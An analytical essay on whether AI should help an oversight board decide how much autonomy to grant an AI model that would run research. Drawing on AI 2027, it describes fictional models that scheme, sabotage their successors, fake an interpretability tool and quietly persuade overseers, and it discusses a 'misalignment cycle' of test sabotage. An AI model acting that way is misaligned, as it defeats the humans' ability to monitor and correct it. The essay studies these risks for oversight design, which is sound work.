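# Should AI help decide how much power AI gets? AI-free review and AI-assisted review compared

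## The decision at issue and how AI can enter it

Organisations that run AI systems have to decide how much those systems may do without human approval. A software company might let an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) change code without an engineer checking the changes first. A hospital might let a model adjust treatments without a doctor's sign-off. Each of these is an expansion of AI authority, meaning a decision that lets AI systems do or decide something that previously needed a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such decisions as routine. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, it advises developers to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, and organisations using the agent to match human intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action.

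Somebody still has to judge, with or without AI's help, whether the agent has proved reliable enough. AI advice may favour AI in ways that reviewers cannot detect, but reviewers who work without it may misjudge a fast-moving, technical matter.

Suppose an AI company's research division asks the oversight board to let the company's newest model run AI research. The model would choose experiments, write and launch the code, read the results, and help train its successor. At present a person approves each step. If the board agrees, people will read reports and keep the power to halt the work, but they will no longer approve each step.

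Real companies are close to this. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide the delegation of AI research into doing the work, reviewing the work, and deciding what to do, in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They find that the leading companies have handed most of the doing to AI agents and are quickly handing over the reviewing. The companies have delegated deciding the least, as people still set the broad direction and make the go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a costly training run or loosen the monitoring of agents. The board's request would hand over a good part of the deciding that people still do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called letting AI systems train themselves "the biggest decision yet" in an interview cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

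This picture of the board is a little idealised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve companies' safety policies and found that only three of the companies had a board-level risk committee. OpenAI's policy is among the strongest on this point because its board may reverse management's decisions. The chief executives of most of the twelve companies keep wide discretion over go/no-go decisions.

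### What the board would be handing over

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, posted a draft for comment titled *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). He distinguishes handing over trust to AIs from handing over decisions to them.

A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could do grave harm if they chose to. Kokotajlo's small example is a programmer who lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write most of a codebase. Security tests suggest that the agent could plant vulnerabilities the programmer would never notice, but the programmer goes ahead because it probably won't. His large example is from *AI 2027*, the group's fictional scenario. By September 2027, many thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 are working in one company's datacentres, where they have helped build the network security and regularly advise the leadership. The company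 then has Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5, and align it, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. If Agent-4 only appears loyal, the result is ruinous for the company and quite possibly for everyone else. The request before the board is nearly the same, apart from its scale.

In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if people still formally approve them. On a small scale, a programmer stops choosing file structures, states a goal, and accepts whatever the agent suggests unless it looks absurd after two seconds' reading. In a large-scale scenario set in July 2028, a system called Safer-4 is instructed to obey a human Oversight Committee, and it does. It also negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee lets the treaty through. Whenever members had objected to earlier proposals, Safer-4 had patiently explained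 why they were wrong and they were persuaded, so objecting had only lost them time. Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king whose word is law but who has a trusted vizier, so anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

A trust handoff can happen long before a decision handoff. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the AIs seize control, the point of no return comes around September 2027, but for months afterwards chief executives and politicians keep arguing and issuing orders that the AIs carry out. The board's request is mostly a trust handoff, but it is also partly a decision handoff because the model would choose the experiments.

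One reader of the draft found the idea of trust handoff vague. The reader pointed out that all of a company's employees acting together could wreck the company, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed them trust. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight and how many checks remain. Kokotajlo granted that the analogy left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. The objection is weaker in the board's case, where one can ask concretely what would still stop the model the day after the board says yes.

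Another reader's reply matters more for the choice between AI-free and AI-assisted review. The reader imagined a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings and analyses from Agent-4. The reader suggested calling this an epistemic handoff, and thought it looked a lot like a disguised decision handoff. The oversight board can make the same kind of handoff before it has granted anything. If its members vote on an AI's summary of an AI's safety tests, they have made an epistemic handoff while still deciding about a trust handoff. Pistillo and colleagues have a similar worry about formal approval. Citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, they note that in organisations where subordinates prepare the options and recommendations, the superiors who sign tend to ratify what the subordinates propose.

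### Where AI can act during the review

The board could use AI for almost anything from checking a spreadsheet to writing the verdict, so it helps to divide its deliberation into stages.

| Stage | What AI could do in the board's case |
|---|---|
| Setting the question | Turn the research division's request into the text on which the board will vote |
| Gathering evidence | Run safety tests on the model, search the records of its past work, summarise both |
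| Forecasting | Estimate how much faster research would go, how likely the model is to sabotage its successor, what rivals will do meanwhile |
| Drafting options | Write up the alternatives, for instance full approval, a six-month trial, permission for research but not for training, or refusal |
| Discussion | Answer members' questions, argue the opposite case, raise a risk that nobody had mentioned |
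| Vote | Recommend a verdict beforehand or write up the reasons afterwards (only people vote) |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies record this kind of involvement whenever they make a high-stakes research decision. In their sample survey, staff tick whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, or flagged a risk that altered the outcome. Chan and colleagues expect some under-reporting, since researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations. None of the sample items covers the wording of the question, which seems to be a gap. A board that meets to discuss "what monitoring should accompany the model's research?" is already partly committed to allowing that research.

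An AI-free review is one in which the reviewers use no AI at the stages the rule names, so the phrase "AI-free" means little unless those stages are specified. A rule that covers only the vote adds almost no work for the board but allows AI at the other five stages. Covering all six would force people to test a frontier model without AI, which they probably cannot do well.

### Three routes by which AI reaches the reviewers

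Even a strict rule applies only once the review begins, and by then AI has already influenced the board in some ways.

The most visible route is advice given during the review, as when a board member asks a model whether the safety argument holds up and changes their vote because of the answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) gave 50 analysts an AI agent randomly set to favour one of two defensible choices. The analysts went with the agent's side on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because the leans were assigned at random, the trial is evidence that experts follow a lean when there is one. It did not test whether AI advice about AI has a slant, meaning a systematic lean towards one answer, intended or not.

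AI can also enter the decision through evidence it produced beforehand, which reaches the board even if AI is banned from the meeting. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents already generate test data and test environments for new models, and summarise, filter and analyse the results. The board's evidence may therefore be largely the work of AI, and some of it may come from the model whose powers the board is about to decide, or from a closely related model.

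The last way AI can enter the decision is through views the reviewers formed when they used AI earlier. A member who has worked with models every day for three years arrives with a sense of how reliable they are and which dangers are serious, and perhaps with a few arguments first read in a model's answer. Nobody can say with much confidence how strong this influence is. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, argue that scientists' evaluations of research ideas shift as they work with AI, contrary to the usual assumption that those evaluations stay fixed, though evaluating research ideas is fairly different from deciding how much authority AI should have.

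Older evidence suggests that professionals misreport what has swayed them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents altered listing prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years in the job, yet the prices influenced their judgments as strongly as they influenced undergraduates'. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly denied it. If board members are like the estate agents, asking them whether AI has shaped their views will not reliably show whether it has, and no rule about the meeting can undo what they already believe. A company could at most look for members whose histories with AI differ.

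### Wrong approval and wrong refusal

The board can make two errors. A wrong approval grants a request it should have refused, and a wrong refusal turns down one it should have granted. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo guesses, without much confidence, that most powerful actors will make both errors by handing off trust too early, so that AIs could take over if they tried, and decisions too late, so that people still delay work the AIs would do better.

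The two errors need not weigh the same, and a little arithmetic shows how the difference bears on the vote. Let *p* be the board's probability that the model is trustworthy enough for the job. Let *B* be the benefit of approving if it is, and *L* the loss from approving if it is not. Refusal counts as zero. Approval then has the better expected result when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

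$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If loss and benefit are equal, the board should approve at anything better than even odds. If the loss is nine times the benefit, it needs to be more than 90% confident, and at ninety-nine times, more than 99%. (These ratios are illustrations. Nobody has measured them for a case like this.)

*L* depends on how reversible a mistake is. If the company would notice a mistake within a week and could withdraw the permission, *L* is roughly a week's damage. The board's case is worse because the model could hide the mistake. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a model with the wrong goals influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would have exposed the problem. The successor has the same fault and is more capable. By the time the board has reason to reconsider, the model will already have handled the evidence the board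 would rely on. After a wrong refusal, by contrast, the board can usually take up the request again three months later with better evidence.

Refusal is usually easier to reverse than a grant of power, but it can also close off options permanently. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI companies expect an early advantage to compound once models help build their successors. If a three-month delay would make a careful company lose its position permanently, *B* is much larger than it looks and the threshold falls. The argument for caution therefore depends on how hard a grant is to reverse, and it applies to other requests only to the extent that they are also hard to reverse. It is weaker for a trial period that the company can really end than for a permanent grant.

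It is hard to know in advance whether a company can really take back power it has given to AI. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post about what follows once AIs are in charge, raises the possibility that they might hand decisions back, for instance because they concluded that the handoff had been a mistake. In each of the post's cases the AIs choose to do this, and a board that had wrongly approved giving them power could not count on that choice. One reader added that institutions can formally continue to exist while the people in them lose the skill to take back control.

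A high threshold also means slightly slanted advice can change the decision. If the board must be 90% confident to approve, advice that raises its confidence from 87% to 92% turns a refusal into an approval, even if every sentence of that advice is true.

### Four positions and three questions

The first position, exclusion, is that the board should keep AI out of the stages that shape its judgment, because the board cannot tell when advice about AI is slanted. Defenders of assistance answer that people will get such a technical question wrong more often without AI, and that the board should use the best help it can find. In a parallel-panel design, one group of reviewers may use AI (the assisted panel) and another may not (the unassisted panel), and the two judge the same request separately before anyone compares their verdicts. The fourth proposal is to consult several independent AI advisors,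 in the hope that their disagreements will expose a slant that would go unnoticed with only one.

The choice between AI-free and AI-assisted review depends largely on whether AI advice about AI is slanted, whether reviewers can tell, and how much worse the board's decisions become without AI. Excluding AI, whether from the whole review or only from one panel, is an option only if a company can keep it up once its staff use AI for nearly everything else.

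## The case for keeping AI out

People who want to keep AI out of the review make four main arguments: an AI advising on AI's powers has a conflict of interest, it could steer the reviewers without their noticing, a wrong approval may be permanent, and an approval should rest on the approvers' own reasoning. These arguments apply to different stages of the review, and none of them clearly justifies keeping AI out of all six stages.

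### Conflict of interest

1. Nobody should judge a case in which they have a stake, because the stake may bend their judgment even when they mean to be fair.
2. An AI that advises on how much authority AI should have may have a stake in the answer.
3. The reviewers cannot find out whether it has one.

Therefore the reviewers should not take its advice on that question.

If the oversight board asks the company's newest model whether the safety evidence is good enough, the model is helping to decide whether it should get more power, which is a conflict of interest. The obvious objection is that the model may not want power, or anything else, and that a system without interests can no more have a conflict of interest than a spreadsheet can have a stake in the budget.

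The company that trained a model has interests, even if the model has none. Suppose the seller of a house offers buyers free valuation software. A sensible buyer would distrust its figure, because the seller decided how the software works. An AI company likewise chooses what its model learns from, which answers training rewards, and what standing instructions the model gets. *AI 2027* describes a fictional case in which the public version of a superhuman model has instructions to improve people's feelings about AI, and nobody tells the public.

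A slant can also arise without anyone intending it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay, warns that developers who train on simple customer feedback will tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear. Such a system would encourage a board that hoped to approve the request and give a nervous board reasons to refuse.

The conflict-of-interest argument holds even if the model has no interests of its own, because its developer may still gain from the request. In that case, the board can consult a model from a developer that gains nothing from the request. A rival company's model is only a partial remedy, since the rival also sells AI and benefits when boards get used to granting AI authority. Switching developers may not help at all if the AI itself has a conflict of interest.

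The people deciding have stakes too. A director with shares gains if research speeds up, and everyone who votes yes gives up some authority. A strict rule against judging one's own cause would leave nobody to decide. Defenders of exclusion can answer that somebody has to vote, and that directors can at least declare their interests, whereas nobody knows what would have to be declared for a model. That seems right, but it only shows that AI should not be the judge. Courts routinely hear witnesses who have a stake in the case and discount what they say. The conflict of interest is a good reason to stop AI from wording the question or recommending a verdict, but a much weaker reason to throw out an AI-run test that somebody else can repeat.

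### Steering that reviewers cannot detect

1. Reviewers can notice a slant in advice only by checking the advice against something they know independently.
2. An AI advisor may know so much more than the reviewers that they cannot check most of what it tells them.
3. An advisor can steer people without saying anything false.

Therefore reviewers who rely on the AI cannot tell whether it has steered them, and they should not rely on it.

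*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the ethics of AI systems that behave like people, uses the term "stealth influence" for steering someone without saying anything false. The system puts one option first, describes it warmly and gently returns to it until the choice feels like the user's own. The user doesn't resist because none of this feels like pressure.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, shows how this might happen with a board. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain, the company that built it. The US government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The story then splits into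 two endings, with a 6–4 committee vote in each.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which knows very well what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure that none appears. Agent-5 also produces reassuring evidence, including a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every test, then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

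In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to reassess. The company then shuts down Agent-4 and builds more transparent models, and by July 2028 it has Safer-4, which really is aligned. The same committee stopped objecting because it always ended up persuaded.

Members of the two committees would have a hard time telling which ending they were in. Both have a brilliant advisor with an answer to everything, and both come away convinced. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why being convinced tells them so little. Let *T* mean that the advisor is trustworthy, *U* that it is not, and *C* that it convinced the members. Then

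$$\frac{P(T\mid C)}{P(U\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid T)}{P(C\mid U)}\times\frac{P(T)}{P(U)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a trustworthy AI advisor would convince a review board 95% of the time, and that a skilled untrustworthy one would too. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so being convinced shouldn't change the board's odds that the advisor is trustworthy. If the board consults the model it is judging and starts out 87% confident in it, finding the model's case convincing is no reason to raise that to 92%. The board needs evidence that an untrustworthy model would have had trouble producing.

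Sceptics reply that people are much harder to persuade than this argument assumes. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives their case. Political canvassing in the US seems to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Sceptics also argue that our ancestors evolved under pressure to resist manipulation, so few easy ways to manipulate us should remain.

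That evidence mostly concerns brief contact with strangers, on subjects where people already have loyalties. A board member's AI assistant is in a better position to influence its user. The essay describes an assistant that is reliably right about things its user can check, so the user starts trusting it about things they cannot check, and eventually lets it filter the news. The essay compares this assistant to an opinionated, charismatic spouse. The analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial mostly followed whichever way their AI agent leaned, even though they had no long relationship with it.

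A better objection is that institutions already supervise experts who know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) takes administrative law as a model. Government agencies know their fields better than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and they may drift from their original goals. The law therefore sets rules for when and what a legislature may delegate, and procedures to keep the agency accountable. A board could similarly require AI advice to include its sources, along with calculations that a person can redo.

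This would help, though probably less than it does with agencies. Caputo himself warns that people may be unable to understand an AI's decisions or tell whether it serves their interests. An agency's staff also quarrel, leak information and testify against their bosses, which many copies of one model might not do.

*AI 2027* also gives some support to AI-assisted review. In the slowdown ending, the researchers catch Agent-4 by isolating older versions of it, asking each the same questions, and finding that their answers contradict one another. They do this with a lie detector they built with help from weaker AI models. A complete ban on AI would have ruled out that help.

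The argument shows that reviewers' sense of having been fairly advised is poor evidence that they were. It does not show how often AI advisors steer reviewers, and it would hold even if no advisor had ever favored either side.

### Irreversibility

1. The board can revisit a wrong refusal, but it may be unable to undo a wrong approval.
2. It is therefore worth accepting some extra wrong refusals to avoid a few wrong approvals.
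3. Reviewers with AI advice are more likely to approve wrongly, and reviewers without it are more likely to refuse wrongly.

Therefore the board should review the request without AI.

The case for keeping AI out depends on a claim about which way each kind of review errs. Irreversibility alone is a reason for caution, but a board can be cautious with AI's help.

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo compares the choice to hiring a chief executive. An untrustworthy one might lie to the board and scheme to remove rivals from it, until the directors try to fire the executive and find that they can't. In *AI 2027*, people lose control less visibly. December 2027 is probably the last month when they could still have controlled their future, but the economy is booming and the holiday season is cheerful. By then senior officials talk to an AI called Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would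 feel to them like losing both a laptop and a best friend. They could keep every legal power to switch it off and still never use it.

A bit of algebra shows how much depends on the direction of the errors. Keep *p*, *B* and *L* from the approval threshold (the chance that the model is trustworthy, the benefit if it is, the loss if it isn't). Let *a* be the share of bad requests that the board approves with AI's help, and *a′* the share it approves without. Let *r* and *r′* be the shares of good requests that it refuses with and without AI. Leaving AI out gives the better expected result when

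$$(1-p)\,L\,(a-a') > p\,B\,(r'-r)$$

Suppose good and bad requests are equally likely and the loss is nine times the benefit. Suppose AI advice raises wrong approvals from 10% to 15%, while leaving AI out raises wrong refusals from 10% to 40%. The left side comes to 0.225*B* and the right side to 0.15*B*, so exclusion wins, even though it makes the reviewers look much worse overall. If the loss only equals the benefit, the left side shrinks to 0.025*B* and exclusion loses badly. It also loses if AI helps reviewers catch dangers they would have missed, because *a* is then smaller than *a′* and the left side is negative. (I.e., no amount of irreversibility helps exclusion if the unassisted board is the one that approves bad requests.)

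The usual objection is that delay does harm too. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the executives' main argument against stopping is that a competitor is only two months behind. Supporters of handoff add that delay forgoes the good capable AI could have done in the meantime. Those who want more time reply that the race creates much of this harm and that governments could slow the race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay recommending an international deal in which the US and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Development that might otherwise take one year would take perhaps a decade, which would also give governments time to work out policy.

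That is a decent reply for governments, but it isn't much use to a company board, which cannot sign a treaty and has to vote while its competitors carry on. The board can say that, unless waiting would make the company lose its position for good, the losses from delay build up month by month and the board can stop them whenever it chooses to approve.

### Whose reasoning is it?

The last argument would apply even if AI advice were excellent.

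1. People affected by an approval are entitled to ask the approvers for their reasons and to hold them responsible.
2. The approvers can answer for the decision only if the reasons are their own.
3. Reasons that an AI supplied and the approvers merely accepted are not their own.

Therefore the approvers should form their reasons without AI.

Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* argues that even if an AI could work out what citizens would judge, nothing ensures that they reached those judgments by debating as free and equal people. Democracy also requires citizens to decide together and be accountable for the decision, which a correct prediction cannot provide. Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* recalls a 1950 Isaac Asimov story in which four giant computers run the world's economy. The world is peaceful and prosperous, but no human chose these results.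 The computers also make what look like costly blunders, which turn out to be deliberate and aimed at people plotting against them.

A signature on an approval does not show whose decision it was. *Situating Vulnerability* recommends looking at how the person reached the decision: whether they had real alternatives, whether the reasons were their own, and whether they could have disagreed. The committee overseeing Safer-4 does poorly by this standard because its members, though free to disagree, had learned that there was no point in doing so.

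The opposing view is that good decisions are what matter. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, defends handing major decisions to AI and argues that, on several plausible views, a decision-making system is desirable because its decisions are good, whether or not there is democratic input. The essay also offers a compromise in which humans keep the resources near them and stay involved in the decisions they care about most. If an AI-assisted board grants the right requests and refuses the wrong ones, the people affected might reasonably not care where its reasons came from.

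Somebody has to judge whether the decisions are good. The board is voting on whether to rely on an AI's judgment, so if it uses an AI's judgment to decide, it has assumed the answer. This objection seems decisive for a first grant of authority. It gets weaker as people build a record of AI advice that they have checked themselves.

Exclusion also has a problem, because nobody's reasons are entirely their own. Directors get theirs from lawyers, engineers and newspapers. Sorota writes of a "paradigm of deference" in which citizens vote every few years and leave daily decisions to officials, and he fears that this has prepared people to defer to AI. One can equally conclude that if deferring to officials is legitimate, borrowing reasons is not disqualifying in itself. A more workable test is whether directors can explain and defend their reasons under questioning, without AI's help. Some directors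 who had used AI would pass. So legitimacy supports an AI-free hearing and vote, and perhaps requiring directors to write their own reasons, but it gives little support to banning AI from evidence gathering.

### The "AI penalty"

Public acceptance of an AI-assisted decision is separate from its legitimacy, but the two are connected because a public body that asks citizens to deliberate needs them to turn up. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested this in a February 2025 survey of 1,850 adults chosen to represent the German population, published as *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* in *Government Information Quarterly*.

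Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online citizens' discussion, drawn at random from a list of twelve that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three of the descriptions, chosen at random, said that AI would do the task, and the other three said that humans would. After each description, the respondent rated their interest in taking part and the quality they expected.

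| | Human facilitation | AI facilitation |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the difference an AI penalty. On the underlying seven-point scale, willingness fell by about 0.3 of a point, so the effect is clear but modest. They also asked people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run format why not. Of these 761 people, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. (An OpenAI model sorted the answers into categories.)

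Nobody in the study took part in a discussion, with or without AI. Tessler and colleagues found in 2024 that people who did take part sometimes preferred what AI facilitation produced. In their preprint, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch called the two results contradictory. In the published version, they give the better explanation that experiments like Tessler's require or pay people to participate, and so miss those who would otherwise not have taken part.

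The study is only indirect evidence about an oversight board. Its respondents were ordinary citizens, directors do not volunteer session by session, and a tool that translates or summarises is very different from one that advises on AI's powers. But the study matters for any public body that wants citizens' views on those powers, because the penalty was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI and smaller among those who saw greater benefits. If the organisers announce that AI will run the discussion, the people most worried about AI are the most likely to stay away, and the remaining group will lean towards AI before any model gives advice.

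### Christiano's proposal: let AIs compete while people think

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a much more ambitious way to protect human judgment: keeping deliberation (working out what we want, learning, settling disagreements) separate from competition (making money, campaigning, fighting wars). Competition pushes people to hand power to whichever AI is available first. When they deliberate, they can wait until they trust an AI's judgment more than their own. He worries that as AI speeds up competition, competition will end up determining what people value.

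One remedy is to pause competition. Christiano's two characters, Alice and Bob, could stop fighting until they have worked out their differences, but they would also have to halt any economic growth that might later give one of them an advantage. He thinks that would be very hard. His alternative is to separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob each have an AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps them safe. Meanwhile, they take as long as they like to decide what they want, then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gathered. If the AIs do this well enough, the competition has little effect on what Alice and Bob conclude.

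Much of this supports keeping AI out. Christiano wants to separate the question of what people should do from the question of which AI design makes the most money. He hopes that people will be isolated from what they cannot understand and will change slowly through ordinary talk with one another. The board could apply this on a small scale by letting the model keep working under its current permissions while the directors deliberate, so that a slow decision costs the company less.

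But the plan cannot help anyone decide whether to trust AI in the first place, because it relies on AIs that people already trust with their money, weapons and safety. In Kokotajlo's terms, a very large trust handoff comes before the protected deliberation. If the AIs have goals of their own, Alice's best way to compete is to empower a system that ends up competing with her. The board is voting on an early step towards such a handoff, so it has to decide without the protection the plan would later provide. The same problem applies to a more recent proposal in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, where the AIs in charge would have a few limited jobs, including securing people's deliberation.

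Christiano himself saw persuasion as the weak point. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but talking also lets each try to manipulate the other. They could deliberate apart for a long time, or agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, but he expected the result to be messy either way.

One reader responded by asking Christiano how Alice could know whether Bob, or the AI speaking for him, was arguing in good faith. If persuasion became powerful enough, small groups whose members trusted one another could still deliberate, but outsiders would not dare listen to what they had learned. Christiano agreed that for groups the line between deliberating and competing is blurred. Another reader pointed out that an AI that does what its operator intends gives rivals a reason to try to influence what the operator intends. In a strange enough situation, the operator may not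 know what they intend and would have to deliberate more to find out, amid the competition that the plan was supposed to keep out.

Wei Dai, whose comments inspired much of what Christiano wrote about persuasion, doubted that protected deliberation would go well even without manipulation. Dai suggested that people may reason as well as they do only because competition punishes those who reason badly, and thought it likely that poor deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% to harder ones, and he saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Neither claimed that these estimates were more than intuitions. Dai has since suggested in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy,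 which means understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad.

Christiano had imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, possibly for a generation. When a reader asked whether biological humans would get that long, he said it might not be realistic.

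## The case for deciding with AI's help

People who want AI in the review worry that without it, a board could fall behind events and approve something ruinous or block something it badly needed. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make this case in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They consider rapid AI progress the greatest source of existential risk today, but they want more AI used in decisions because good assistants "could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping us make sense of rapidly evolving situations".

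The argument is largely about the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Some create dangers and others help people deal with dangers, and at the present pace a few months could decide which come first. A forecasting tool can't inform an oversight board's vote if it arrives a month later. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want people to build such tools deliberately, without waiting for the market, and to help institutions with oversight duties automate their work.

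Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes specific tools, including an assistant that briefs people before a decision, a coach that questions them about their reasons, and a program that warns them when they are about to do something they may regret. Its sketches of forecasting and scenario planning are detailed enough to try out on the board's case.

### Forecasts and scenarios for the board

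Suppose a director asks the forecasting tool whether it is safe to let the model run the company's research. Nobody could score an answer to that, so the tool turns it into several questions with definite answers. One might be whether the company's monitors will record an unauthorised change to a training run within six months of approval. Another might be whether an outside auditor will find faults in the successor that the model's own tests missed. The director then picks the questions closest to what she meant.

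For each question, a system trained for forecasting then looks for reference classes, groups of past cases similar enough to give a starting rate, such as how often the company has had to withdraw a permission from an agent. It adjusts that rate for the details of this case, using the company's private records if the board allows, and produces a probability. The director gets the number with an explanation, a note on how the scored question differs from hers, and a warning if the tool has a poor record on such questions.

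Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible, because forecasting questions eventually resolve, so developers can score the predictions and train on the scores. But this works badly for the question the board most needs answered. If the model sabotages its successor and nobody notices, the question "will anyone find sabotage?" resolves as no, and a forecaster who said no gets a good score. Such training improves forecasts of trouble that people detect, but possibly no others. Forethought concedes more broadly that past rates help least with some of the most important questions.

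Scenario planning is for exploring what might happen and why. In the board's case, it would go roughly like this:

1. A director describes a plan, for instance approval for six months with weekly reports.
2. The tool asks about details she left open, such as how far behind the nearest rival is. She can fix each one or let it vary.
3. The tool lists the main actors (the research division, the model, the monitoring team, the rival, a regulator) and gathers background on them.
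4. Language models play the actors, as in a role-playing game, while a "game master" model judges what comes of their choices.
5. The tool repeats the game hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments decided it. The director can then ask what would change if the reports were daily.

The game master is the weak point. If 4% of the runs end in sabotage, that figure mostly reflects a language model's assumptions about how AI behaves, which is part of what the board is trying to find out. Forethought warns that a bias in the game master would distort everything after it, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. The runs could still be useful as a list of risks. If the company moves its monitoring staff to another project in month four of one run, the board should discuss that risk, whatever its probability.

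### Too much to read, too little time

The simplest argument for AI assistance is the workload. A frontier model's test results and work logs can contain far more text than a few part-time directors could read in a year. Forethought also expects that AI progress may become too fast for people to follow without automated help.

Speed matters for accuracy too. If the board spends six months on a careful review without AI, the company may by then have replaced the model, and the board's verdict will be about a system nobody uses any more. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and argues that some threats may call for decisions faster than any human could make them. (Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay while visiting Forethought.)

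The board can take weeks over its vote, and once someone has gathered and sorted the evidence, its members can weigh it in a few long meetings. So the workload argument for AI's help is strong for gathering evidence but fairly weak for the vote.

### A ban that binds only the reviewers

If a board bars AI from its review, the people seeking its approval can still use it. The research division can use the newest model to draft its request and rehearse polished answers to the questions directors are likely to ask. The directors would have to evaluate the request and those answers without similar help.

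In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) describes the same problem in citizens' panels, where experts and well-resourced groups often know much more than the other participants, which distorts the outcome. Weinberg's remedies include plain-language summaries of technical documents during the session, built-in fact-checking, and explanations pitched at each participant's level. However, participants who get different explanations may end up arguing from different facts.

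Forethought proposes a more combative tool. A user would click on any claim and get a report on the speaker's likely incentives and on what the claim suggests about facts the speaker has not disclosed. For the division's request, it might point out that the division ran fourteen safety tests but reported only eleven.

It could do so only if it had the records, which the division keeps. Forethought admits that people with private information would keep a large advantage, and that tools like this would give them more reason to be selective about what they reveal. The board therefore needs access to the division's files at least as much as it needs AI. It also needs to know which AI it is using, because a model that helped write the request is not an independent adviser on it.

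When those two conditions are met, this seems the best argument for assistance. It supports using AI to question the request, but much less so letting AI recommend the verdict. Similarly, people who hire a lawyer because the other side has one still decide for themselves whether to settle.

### Weaker AI as a judge of stronger AI

The conflict of interest is worst when the board asks the new model about itself, but the board could ask an older, weaker model instead. Ryan Greenblatt builds a much larger plan on this idea in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research published in February 2026. He uses "defer" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. That is far more than taking advice, but his reasons for starting with weaker systems also apply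 to advisors.

People can oversee a weaker model's work more easily, so training is more likely to have given it the aims they intended. A weaker model is also less likely to be a schemer, which hides its real goals and works against the people in charge. Greenblatt would start with AIs no cleverer than top human experts, though they might think more than thirty times faster. These AIs would help decide whether to build and trust something stronger. He hopes each generation would be good enough to make the next more trustworthy. He is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but unsure how hard it is to start the process.

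The board could have last year's model, which has a long record at the company, search the new model's logs for contradictions and design tests for it. The board would learn a great deal if the older model found a lie that a person could confirm, but not much if it found nothing, because the new model might be capable enough to fool it. The board could also have several different models check one another.

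### The price of waiting

Outside dangers may be growing while a board deliberates. Greenblatt's list includes other companies' misaligned AIs, foreign adversaries and terrorists with access to AI. If the new model could reduce those dangers, each month of review delays that reduction.

That price can go into the inequality for when leaving AI out gives the better expected result. Let *D* be the expected cost of the extra time that an AI-free review takes. The condition becomes

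$$(1-p)\,L\,(a-a') > p\,B\,(r'-r) + D$$

In the earlier example where the loss was nine times the benefit, excluding AI came out ahead by 0.075*B*. If the AI-free review takes three months longer, losing more than 0.025*B* for each month of delay reverses that result. *D* should include only dangers that approval would have reduced. A reckless rival is dangerous whatever the board does, and approving the request might only make the rival hurry.

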